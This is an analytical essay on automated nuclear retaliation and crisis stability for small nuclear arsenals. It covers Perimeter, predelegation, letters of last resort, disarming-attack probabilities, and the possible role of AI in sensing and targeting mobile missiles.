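# Automated nuclear retaliation and crisis stability for states with small arsenals

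## Second strikes, small arsenals and crisis stability

Automated nuclear retaliation launches a state's nuclear weapons, or releases the authority to launch them, once set conditions are met, without a new decision by the national leader. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the later Cold War. Automation is meant to address the fear that an attack could leave a state unable to retaliate, either because it has lost its weapons or because nobody remains to order their use. States with few weapons have more reason for that fear than the United States or Russia.

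North Korea is a clear case. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, puts its arsenal at about 60 assembled warheads in January 2026. Kim Jong Un alone commands them. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, as well as conventional aircraft and missiles that could strike the weapons, Kim, or both. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, they said they wanted to ensure that Iran could not build nuclear weapons. North Korean state media credit the country's "nuclear shield and sword" with sparing it such an operation, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*.

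That protection depends on whether an attacker expects retaliation. If one wave of strikes could destroy all 60 warheads, the attacker would have little to fear from them. The same would be true if the strikes missed every warhead but killed Kim and cut communications with the missile units, and no one else could order a launch.

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked, and it is secure if no attack could prevent it. A disarming attack aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. A decapitation attack targets the leaders and communications that a state needs to use its nuclear weapons, and it may leave the weapons themselves untouched.

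To retaliate with its surviving weapons, a state needs nuclear command and control, meaning the people, rules, sensors and communications through which it decides on nuclear use, orders it and prevents it. Sensors or surviving units report an attack, officers judge whether the report is real, the leader or a deputy decides, and an order goes to crews, who check that it is genuine before they act. These steps take time even when the system works, and the decision can come only after the warning arrives. A 2025 US Department of Defense assessment that Kristensen and Korda cite reported that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Korda warns that leaders in authoritarian systems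 may not receive accurate data during a nuclear crisis.

### Why survival counts for more than ownership

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the assumption, common among Western writers in the 1950s, that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anybody. Wohlstetter was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked largely for the US Air Force. As an example of the assumption, he cited the journalist Richard Rovere, who thought aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers.

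Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the United States spread the bombers over ten bases, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside a bomb crater, he put the chance of one bomber surviving an attack of that size at about one in a million. Any bombers already in the air would have to get past alerted air defences. He concluded that "a capability to strike second" is what deters. A state can own many weapons without having that capability, because one old atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a whole field of modern jets and missiles.

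He then listed the requirements for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without dangerous false alarms and accidents. It must survive the attack. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. Its bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory, and they must get through the defences there and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failure to meet any one of these requirements prevents retaliation. Automation addresses the decision and its communication, but it may worsen the peacetime problem of false alarms.

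The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that measures against surprise attack exist to protect weapons rather than people. If each side's weapons are safe, neither side can win by a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to rush and both populations are safer. By this reasoning, a weapon that can destroy cities but not the opponent's missiles is less provocative than one accurate enough to destroy those missiles.

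Some military commentators of Wohlstetter's day thought he worried too much, because an attacker can never be certain of destroying everything and that doubt alone ought to deter. Wohlstetter answered that they had confused the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's, since the attacker chooses the day and the method and can study the defender's weak points for years beforehand. His answer is strong for bomber bases at known locations, but weaker for missiles on trucks that move between tunnels, because the attacker may not know where to aim. It also leaves open how much damage is enough to deter an attack. Wohlstetter compared the harm from a few surviving bombs with what Russia had suffered in the past, and found it small. A US president considering an attack on North Korea might regard the loss of a single city as far too much.

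### Crisis stability and the ways wars widen

Schelling explained the danger of vulnerable weapons by describing a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both may want the burglar simply to leave. Yet each may think that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same, so either could fire in the sincere belief that he is defending himself. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It is dangerous only if shooting first brings an advantage. If each were sure he could shoot back after being hit, both would have much less reason to shoot first.

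Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first out of fear that the other will. It can exist between deeply hostile states, and may be missing on paper even between states that trust each other completely if each could disarm the other.

Schelling had two roughly matched powers in mind, and the fear works differently between unequal ones. North Korea cannot disarm the United States, so a first strike could not save it from retaliation. But if Kim expected to lose his warheads within the hour, he might prefer to fire them, and American commanders who guessed this would have their own reason to move quickly. Kristensen and Korda note that a single missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders who depend on silos may feel more pressure to launch early in a crisis.

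"Strategic stability" is a wider and looser phrase than "crisis stability", which concerns a single cause of war, the fear of being struck first. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review gives the traditional sense, in which rivals deter each other and lack an incentive to escalate during a conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), an essay in the same roundtable, uses the phrase for a balance of capabilities and intentions that the countries concerned perceive as stable, so that none needs to start or widen a war unless it deliberately chooses to. A relationship can therefore be strategically stable and still end in war if one side decides that its core interests require it.

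Wars can also escalate for reasons that have little to do with that fear. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line, for instance by using a nuclear weapon to halt a battle it is losing. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts intentionally but misjudges what the act will mean to the other. Accidental escalation results from something nobody in authority chose, such as a machine failing, a crew misreading an order, or an officer acting without permission. Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. For example, a leader who orders a launch because of a false warning acts on purpose, but on a mistaken belief.

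The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came close to inadvertent escalation. India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess also have nuclear missions. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, but a Pakistani commander could have mistaken the strikes for the start of a disarming attack. The danger is greater when a missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, because the target cannot tell from the missile's flight which one is coming. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all field such missiles.

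### The always/never dilemma

Any state with nuclear weapons wants them to work every time its leaders order their use, and never to launch or detonate without that order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), because most measures that help meet one goal make the other harder to meet.

Locks are the simplest example. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written by Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen in 1959, proposed that as the United States scattered its weapons more widely, it should fit them with locks that open only with a code from a responsible command. Such a lock stops a thief or a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if everyone who knows the code has died. Predelegation, or giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, keeps retaliation possible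 after a decapitation, but it leaves the decision to more people, some of them frightened and badly informed. Wohlstetter had already warned that forces that rely on extremely decentralised control to survive run a higher risk of accidents over long years of peace.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, studied the "never" side in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents in the US nuclear forces. The roundtable's *Introduction* retells one of his cases, from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alert that spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling the start of a war. No weapon had malfunctioned and nobody had disobeyed. Nuclear-armed interceptors did not take off because an officer had better information than the alarm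 system and enough time to recognise the mistake.

A state with few weapons faces the dilemma when it decides how to store them. Pakistan stores its warheads away from their launchers, which makes an unauthorised launch very hard. But crews would then have to fetch and mount the warheads during a war, from sites that an enemy may have found. India long did the same, but it now puts some missiles in sealed canisters and sends submarines on patrol. Kristensen and Korda read these moves as a possible shift towards mounting some warheads in peacetime.

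### Seven arsenals

Governments publish little about their nuclear stockpiles, so analysts estimate them from the missiles and aircraft they can observe and from the plutonium and enriched uranium a state has probably produced. The two methods can give different figures. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) says Israel has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but puts its stockpile at about 90, based on the number of aircraft and missiles available to carry the warheads and on US intelligence estimates.

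The table gives Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 warhead estimates for the seven nuclear-armed states other than the United States and Russia. A deployed warhead is one on a missile or at a base with operational forces. The deployed figures for China and India are especially uncertain.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of these, deployed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
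| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

Estimates for North Korea vary more than the table suggests. The figure of 60 covers assembled warheads, but the country may have enough material for at least 90. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives a range of about 60 to 100 for July 2026, with capacity for another 7 to 18 a year. In August 2026 President Trump spoke of 57 weapons. A day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said 80 to 120, then explained that the number came from a private research institute, according to *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (The Korea Times, 2026). The highest of these estimates, 127 to 150, was made in November 2025 by Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, according to *North Korea Currently Has Up to 150 Nuclear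 Warheads* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025). Lee's total includes 115 to 131 warheads that use uranium, so it depends largely on how much uranium North Korea has enriched, which outsiders cannot measure directly.

Even an exact warhead count would not show how vulnerable a state is, because that also depends on where the warheads are. Britain has 225, but the ones most likely to survive a surprise attack are the 40 or so on the one submarine at sea at any given time. This arrangement is under strain, with patrols now reportedly lasting 150 to 200 days, up from 60 to 70 in the 1970s, because overhauls of the ageing fleet run late. Pakistan has three-quarters as many warheads as Britain and none at sea. India may sometimes have about 12 at sea, all on a single submarine. China has more than twice Britain's stockpile but keeps most of it in storage, and its new missile silos are fixed and visible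 on satellite images.

More warheads do not protect a state against decapitation either. If only Kim can order their use, and he has neither given a successor that power nor left instructions in case he is killed, killing him would prevent retaliation whether North Korea had 57 warheads or 150.

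## What counts as automated retaliation

A leader who might die in the first minutes of a war can arrange retaliation in advance by leaving written orders, giving subordinates authority to act alone, or setting up a machine that reacts to the attack. Journalists often call any of these a "dead hand", but they differ considerably in how much human judgement they involve once the attack has begun.

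Automated retaliation is nuclear retaliation that needs no new decision by the national leader. Under full automation, no human acts between the triggering conditions and the launch. Under partial automation, a machine checks the conditions, then passes the authority to launch to a human. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines automated retaliation more narrowly, as a computer system that can launch nuclear weapons on its own once someone has turned it on. This definition covers only full automation.

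### Four questions

These arrangements differ in what triggers the response, who or what checks the trigger, who can stop the response, and when the arrangement is active.

The trigger might be a radar track, a nuclear explosion on home soil, a loss of communication with the capital, or some combination. An early trigger such as a radar track can let a state launch its weapons before they are destroyed, but it is easier to misidentify than an explosion. An officer who knows the recent news may check the trigger by comparing several reports, or a circuit may check it by comparing a reading with a threshold.

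Who can stop the response depends partly on whether the system launches if no one acts. Some designs require a person to turn a key before launch, while others launch at the end of a countdown unless someone orders a stop. A system that is kept off in peacetime should not misfire then, but a surprise attack may come before anyone has turned it on.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who or what checks it | Who can stop it | When it is active |
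|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensors report incoming missiles | Officers, then the leader | The leader, by giving no order | Whenever sensors and forces are on alert |
| Predelegation | Circumstances the leader described in advance | The subordinate | The subordinate, or the leader if still in contact | Until the leader withdraws the authority |
| Sealed orders | Destruction of the government | The commander who holds them | The commander or crew, by disobeying | Throughout a patrol |
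| Partial automation | Preset readings | A machine | The human who receives authority | Always, or only in a crisis |
| Full automation | Preset readings | A machine | Nobody, unless the design allows a recall | Always, or only in a crisis |

Launch on warning is not automated retaliation because the leader still decides whether to launch, although the process is fast and relies heavily on machines. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the timing in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the US Defense Department. Satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and radar could confirm it about 14 minutes before. He thought this left enough time even if the leadership took more than ten minutes to decide, since an order needed only 13 seconds to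 reach every launch site.

Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, doubts that Soviet leaders ever planned to rely on warning alone. In his account, they would have responded to an alarm by issuing a "preliminary command", which connected the launch circuits without launching anything, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), which Podvig runs, the same command authorised the military to retaliate under certain conditions, probably including loss of contact with the central command. Because the command authorises retaliation in advance, a leader who has issued it has less need to rush.

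Conditional authority of this kind is a form of predelegation. Schwartz and Horowitz note that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave subordinates authority to launch in various circumstances. Predelegation is not automated retaliation because the subordinate judges whether those circumstances have arisen and whether to fire, even though the national leader makes no new decision.

Britain's letters of last resort are harder to classify. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, and each boat carries its letter in a safe. According to the historian Peter Hennessy's *The Secret State*, a commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The known options are to retaliate, to hold fire, to use the commander's own judgement,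 or to join an allied navy. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

If a prime minister's letter of last resort orders retaliation, the decision is made in advance and the commander only has to establish that the condition for it has been met. This is automated retaliation by standing order, although people carry out every step. A letter that tells the commander to use his own judgement is predelegation, and one that forbids firing is neither. Since only the prime minister knows what the letter says, an attacker has to allow for every possibility.

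### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described the extreme case of automated retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined that the United States could spend about $10 billion to build a device able to kill everyone on Earth. Engineers would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. The system would always be on, and if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device and nobody could stop it.

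Kahn wrote that people want a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine did well on everything except control. An enemy could not hope that a frightened president would relent, because the president would have no part in the decision to retaliate. Kahn still found the machine unacceptable, because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

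Kahn then applied the argument to real policy. If it was wrong to risk the three billion people then alive to prevent a surprise attack, he asked, how many would it be right to risk? Ordinary deterrence also accepts some chance of killing enormous numbers of people. Kahn argued that a government must choose a deterrent by considering both how well it deters and what will happen if it fails.

A doomsday machine combines an automatic trigger with a weapon that kills everyone, though either could exist without the other. The Soviet machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove* (1964) has both. In *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, P. D. Smith recalls that it consists of some fifty huge hydrogen bombs jacketed in "cobalt thorium G", whose fallout would circle the Earth for 93 years. Smith says a real doomsday machine became operational twenty years later. He means Perimeter, which had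 no such bombs and would have used the Soviet Union's existing missiles. It is also disputed whether Perimeter's trigger was automatic.

### Perimeter step by step

Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter because they feared decapitation. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear took hold in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, said during Korobushin's interview that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

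Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, reconstruct how the system worked from interviews with former Soviet officials and from press accounts. During a crisis, somebody in authority would first decide to switch it on. Kataev described this step as unblocking a "no-fire mechanism" at the centre, according to *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010).

Once switched on, the system monitored a network of sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and air pressure that together indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for communications with the General Staff, the high command in Moscow, then waited between 15 minutes and an hour. If no order to halt arrived, it transferred launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.

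This account of the waiting period is doubtful because it differs from a source that Horowitz and colleagues draw on heavily, Nicholas Thompson's *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. In Thompson's (2009) version, if the line to the General Staff still worked and the period passed without further signs of attack, the system shut itself down, on the assumption that someone in Moscow was alive to order a response. If the line was dead, authority passed to the bunker at once. Horowitz and colleagues' version therefore gives surviving leaders up to an hour to intervene, while Thompson's gives them no time if an attack has cut their communications.

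The officers in the bunker would then decide whether to launch the command rockets, which carried radio transmitters. Korobushin said these rockets stood in special silos able to withstand 240 kilograms of pressure per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary Soviet missile silos. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, continuously broadcasting the launch order and the codes that authorised it, and missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too.

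Soviet forces tested this last stage on 13 November 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith 2009) reports that they launched a missile from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and that about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites observed the launch, but analysts saw nothing unusual in it. The test is good evidence that a rocket could relay an order, but it is not evidence of who or what would have given that order in a war.

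### Where the accounts conflict

Korobushin is the main source for the claim that the system was fully automatic. In December 1992 he told John Hines, senior author of *Soviet Intentions*, that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. He said light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Kataev also described command rockets that launched once the sensors reacted, but only if leaders had already removed the block. He said the centre could also launch these rockets directly if it detected an attack and had no time for normal procedures.

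Korobushin and Kataev are not fully independent witnesses. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, with Kataev joining in, and only a summary from notes survives. Hines and his co-authors tried to question people separately so that they would not influence one another, but admitted that this was not always possible. Korobushin also had some reason to make Soviet retaliation sound certain, because he brought up the system when asked about an American plan for selective nuclear strikes, which he said "would have been futile".

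Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave Hines a different story. He said he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger and its sensors, and that the head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. According to the interview summary that Hines and colleagues printed, the trigger "was never realized". Surikov's account also rests on notes, but he had little obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design.

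An internal memo from 1985 suggests that the Soviet Union had not built a fully automatic retaliation system by then. Podvig published part of it in *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006). The memo was written by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee department for military industry. He complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis while notifying the adversary. He probably would not have complained if the system already existed, and he was writing after the test of November 1984. A fully automatic version could have followed later, but Podvig reads the Soviet documents as showing that the idea lacked support and that the command system never operated in that mode.

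The 2001 chapter explains why officials may have held back. Under the original plan, leaders could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would launch unless a stop order arrived within a set time. This would have guaranteed retaliation if the leaders died, while letting them cancel it if the alarm was false. The planners worried that the process might be impossible to stop once it had started. Their caution fits a design standard that Podvig reports from another Soviet expert, Gennady Khromov, under which an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

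Perimeter's command rockets certainly entered service, but its automatic trigger probably did not, so whether the Soviet Union "fully deployed" the system depends on which part is meant. The 2001 chapter lists three types of command rocket, based on successive Soviet missiles, the last of which was then still in use. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that some former officials denied that a dead hand ever became operational, and add that it is unclear whether those officials meant only a fully automatic one. The distinction is easily lost. Schwartz and Horowitz, for example, write in their abstract that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system, but call Perimeter "semiautonomous" in their main text.

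Perimeter may have been only partially automated, or less than that. In Horowitz and colleagues' account, a machine establishes that the conditions hold and then transfers authority to the officers, which makes Perimeter partially automated. Hoffman instead described officers in the bunker working through a checklist of three conditions. The 2001 chapter lists three that a command centre must meet before launching without the leader: prior permission from the leader, confirmed loss of contact with him, and nuclear explosions on home territory. If the officers do the checking themselves, Perimeter is closer to predelegation supported by an exceptionally durable radio system. Podvig concedes that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers would have had.

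Perimeter's present state is even harder to establish. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty, but he did not make clear how it worked. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system however modern it was, and The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned earlier reports that Perimeter would trigger launches automatically. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the "dead hand" in a public quarrel with President Trump in July 2025. None of this shows whether Russia has since added the trigger that Akhromeev rejected. Podvig thinks the basic procedures are probably still the Soviet ones.

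The United States had most of the same parts, including command rockets and seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. Thompson writes that it never joined them into a system for retaliation because it feared an accident. A US network that came into service in 1968 could keep sending a launch order after an attack had destroyed the command centres, but a person had to start it. Machines that relay a human's order are very common in nuclear forces and do not amount to automated retaliation.

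### Borderline cases

Suppose a missile commander has standing orders to fire if he loses contact with the capital for six hours. This is automated retaliation because the leader has fixed the response in advance and the condition alone triggers it, although it is neither full nor partial automation because no machine is involved. The commander may notice that a storm has brought down his aerial, and he may disobey, but considering whether firing makes sense is not part of his orders. North Korea's 2022 law, which calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, could describe either an officer with such orders or a machine.

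A machine that only recommends a launch falls outside the definition because the leader still decides, but it can influence that decision. In the late Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American power and was supposed to warn leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could prevent decisive US superiority. Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched their leaders' beliefs. The program's output then reinforced those beliefs, perhaps more strongly because many of the leaders had trained as engineers and trusted numbers.

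The hardest case to classify is an officer who has authority to launch, a few minutes to decide, and no information except what the machine provides. Formally this is partial automation, since he can refuse. Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, what he would do alone in the bunker with the sensors triggered and the timers running. Yarynich said he couldn't tell whether he would push the button.

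Experience with conventional weapons suggests that many people would follow the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews held the final decision to fire, but they trusted radar systems that had misidentified the planes. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a habit of "trusting the system without question" across the Patriot force. Researchers call this tendency to defer to a machine "automation bias". An officer is a real check only if he can get information the machine lacks and has time to use it, as did the Soviet duty officer who rejected a false satellite alarm in 1983.

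### Fixed rules and learned models

Perimeter's designers imagined a system that followed a fixed rule. If leaders have switched the system on, the sensors indicate a nuclear explosion, and the line to the General Staff is dead, launch authority passes to the crew in the bunker. A threshold for each sensor, a timer and some wiring are enough to carry out this rule. Engineers can read such a rule, test each part and predict its output for any set of readings.

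A fixed rule covers only the situations its designers foresaw. If a warhead exploded by accident during a crisis and severed the cables to Moscow, every condition of the rule above would be met, though nobody had attacked. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might well have assumed a single explosion was an accident and declined to retaliate. The rule does not allow for that judgment unless it is changed, for instance to require several explosions far apart. That change would prevent retaliation against an attacker who needed only one bomb.

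A learned model, the basis of most modern AI, derives its rule from examples instead of having a person write it. Engineers give it many examples with labels such as "missile launch" and "sunlight on cloud", and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Given new data, it returns a score, perhaps a 97 per cent probability of attack. Someone must still choose the score at which to act, so connecting the model to a launch circuit would also require a fixed rule.

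Automated retaliation does not require modern AI. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that Soviet rockets would fire automatically. This was a boast, but Surikov's later design needed only sensors and circuits. Horowitz and colleagues point out that systems built on if-then rules have worked in nuclear forces for decades, as they have in airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants.

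AI could help automated systems interpret evidence that is too varied for simple thresholds. This matters most for an attack without nuclear weapons. If conventional missiles killed a country's leader and destroyed his headquarters, Perimeter's radiation sensors would register nothing. A rule based only on lost contact would trigger a response, but it would do the same after a power cut. A learned model might distinguish an attack from a power cut by combining radar tracks, seismic readings, radio traffic and reports from military units. It might also recognise an attack sooner, while some of the country's own missiles could still escape.

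A model used for automated retaliation would be hard to train because no large collection of real nuclear attacks exists. Engineers would have to use simulated attacks, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, and the model would reproduce any errors in the simulations. Models have improved greatly since Horowitz and colleagues judged them too immature for nuclear operations in 2019, but there are still too few real attacks to train them on. An enemy or a third party could also try to deceive the model with false signals or tamper with its training data.

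AI may influence retaliation without being connected to a launch circuit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he thought it almost certain that states would use it in the surrounding intelligence and surveillance networks. A leader could then make every decision in person without knowing that an AI model had selected or interpreted the evidence behind it.

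## What a disarming attack must achieve, and what automation can repair

To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker must destroy every weapon the state could fire back, within minutes or hours. If the state has N launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability p, the probability of destroying them all is p^N, which falls quickly as N grows.

| Launchers | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
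|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would still fail to disarm a state with 20 launchers about two times in three. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 20, the chance of destroying each one, p, would have to be about 0.995. That is hard to achieve because the attacker has to find the launcher, strike before it moves, and use a weapon that works. If each of these steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, p is only 0.86, and the chance of destroying all 20 launchers drops to about 5 per cent.

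The formula assumes that the attacker's successes are independent of one another, which they rarely are. If a spy hands over a list of hiding places, or code-breakers start reading the missile units' radio traffic, many launchers become easier to hit at once. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has an even chance of such a breakthrough, which would make him certain to destroy every launcher. Without it, p is 0.90. The average is still 0.95, as in the table's middle column, but the chance of destroying all 50 launchers is about 50 per cent instead of 8. Building another 50 would barely help, since the breakthrough would expose those too.

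Shared causes can also save launchers. For example, if the attack plan leaks, the whole force may disperse before the first missile arrives. But for a given average p, linked outcomes make the loss of every launcher more likely than the simple formula implies, so a state gains more from hiding its weapons in several different ways than from adding launchers of one kind.

### Accuracy and sensing

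Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology has been raising p. "Counterforce" means attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons. States have traditionally protected those weapons by hardening them in silos and bunkers, hiding them, and having many of them. Lieber and Press think better accuracy has undermined hardening, better sensors have undermined hiding, and cuts since the Cold War have reduced the numbers.

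*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, used unclassified models to estimate the chance that a missile would destroy a hardened silo. For a warhead from an American submarine, the estimate rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017. The brief concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 hardened silos.

That conclusion depends on aiming several warheads at each silo, because with one apiece the chance of destroying all 200 would be practically zero. In the past, attackers had trouble aiming more than one at a silo, since the first explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive. Jan Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, writes that Lieber and Press expect accuracy to remove this problem. In their view, some warheads will still fail in flight, but those that arrive won't miss, so the attacker can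 send extras to make up for the failures.

If failures are independent, a silo targeted by three warheads, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, has a one in a thousand chance of surviving. At that rate, an attack on 200 silos takes 600 warheads and has about an 82 per cent chance of destroying every silo, while an attack on 20 silos takes 60 warheads and has a 98 per cent chance. With the 1985 submarine warhead, the attacker would have needed 49 shots per silo for even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. A small arsenal in fixed silos is therefore very vulnerable to a US attack unless its missiles launch before the warheads land.

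Hidden weapons are harder to target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. They also mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could watch, and judged its mobile missiles vulnerable to detection and destruction. Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that this result does not apply to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. That exception does little for small states, because they have fewer roads to watch.

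Critics have mostly attacked the argument as it applies to the great powers. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American missile submarines. Ludvik adds that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about Soviet submarines, and that readers may overestimate how easy mobile launchers are to find. These objections do not show that the missiles of a state with only a few dozen on land would survive an attack, though destroying every launcher on a road is much harder than showing that sensors could watch it.

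### Finding and hitting mobile missiles

Recent work examines whether AI closes that gap, including a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Engineers could train a model on pictures of launchers, many of them from public parades, and use it to sort the backlog. He thought this might shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that drones could stay over a launcher's operating area while software combines their data with data from other sources in near real time.

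Finding a launcher only helps an attacker if the launcher is still there when the weapon arrives. Suppose a truck drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just after a satellite passes. If the attacker's missile lands 30 minutes later, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile lands after ten minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to a third cuts the area to a ninth, though roads and terrain would reduce both figures. AI helps the attacker by shortening the time between the picture and the order to fire, but it can't shorten the missile's flight.

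In the public models that Winter-Levy described, the attacker covers the remaining area with nuclear warheads, so a faster launcher forces the attacker to use more of them. Lalwani listed other cheap countermeasures, drawing on a paper by Thomas MacDonald, a former Carnegie researcher. The defender can hang netting over roads, move at chosen times, build decoys that look and behave like launchers, or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. If 20 real launchers travel among 80 convincing decoys, the attacker has to follow and perhaps strike 100 vehicles. Decoys can also fool the software, and Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI (2025) list vulnerability to such deliberate deception among the main weaknesses of military AI.

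Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist, questioned in Inside Science whether anyone could reliably combine all this information and get it in time to the people who would act on it. AI has advanced a great deal since the coalition's failed hunt in Iraq, and combining the data now looks more feasible. Reliability remains in doubt because nobody can rehearse the operation against the real target.

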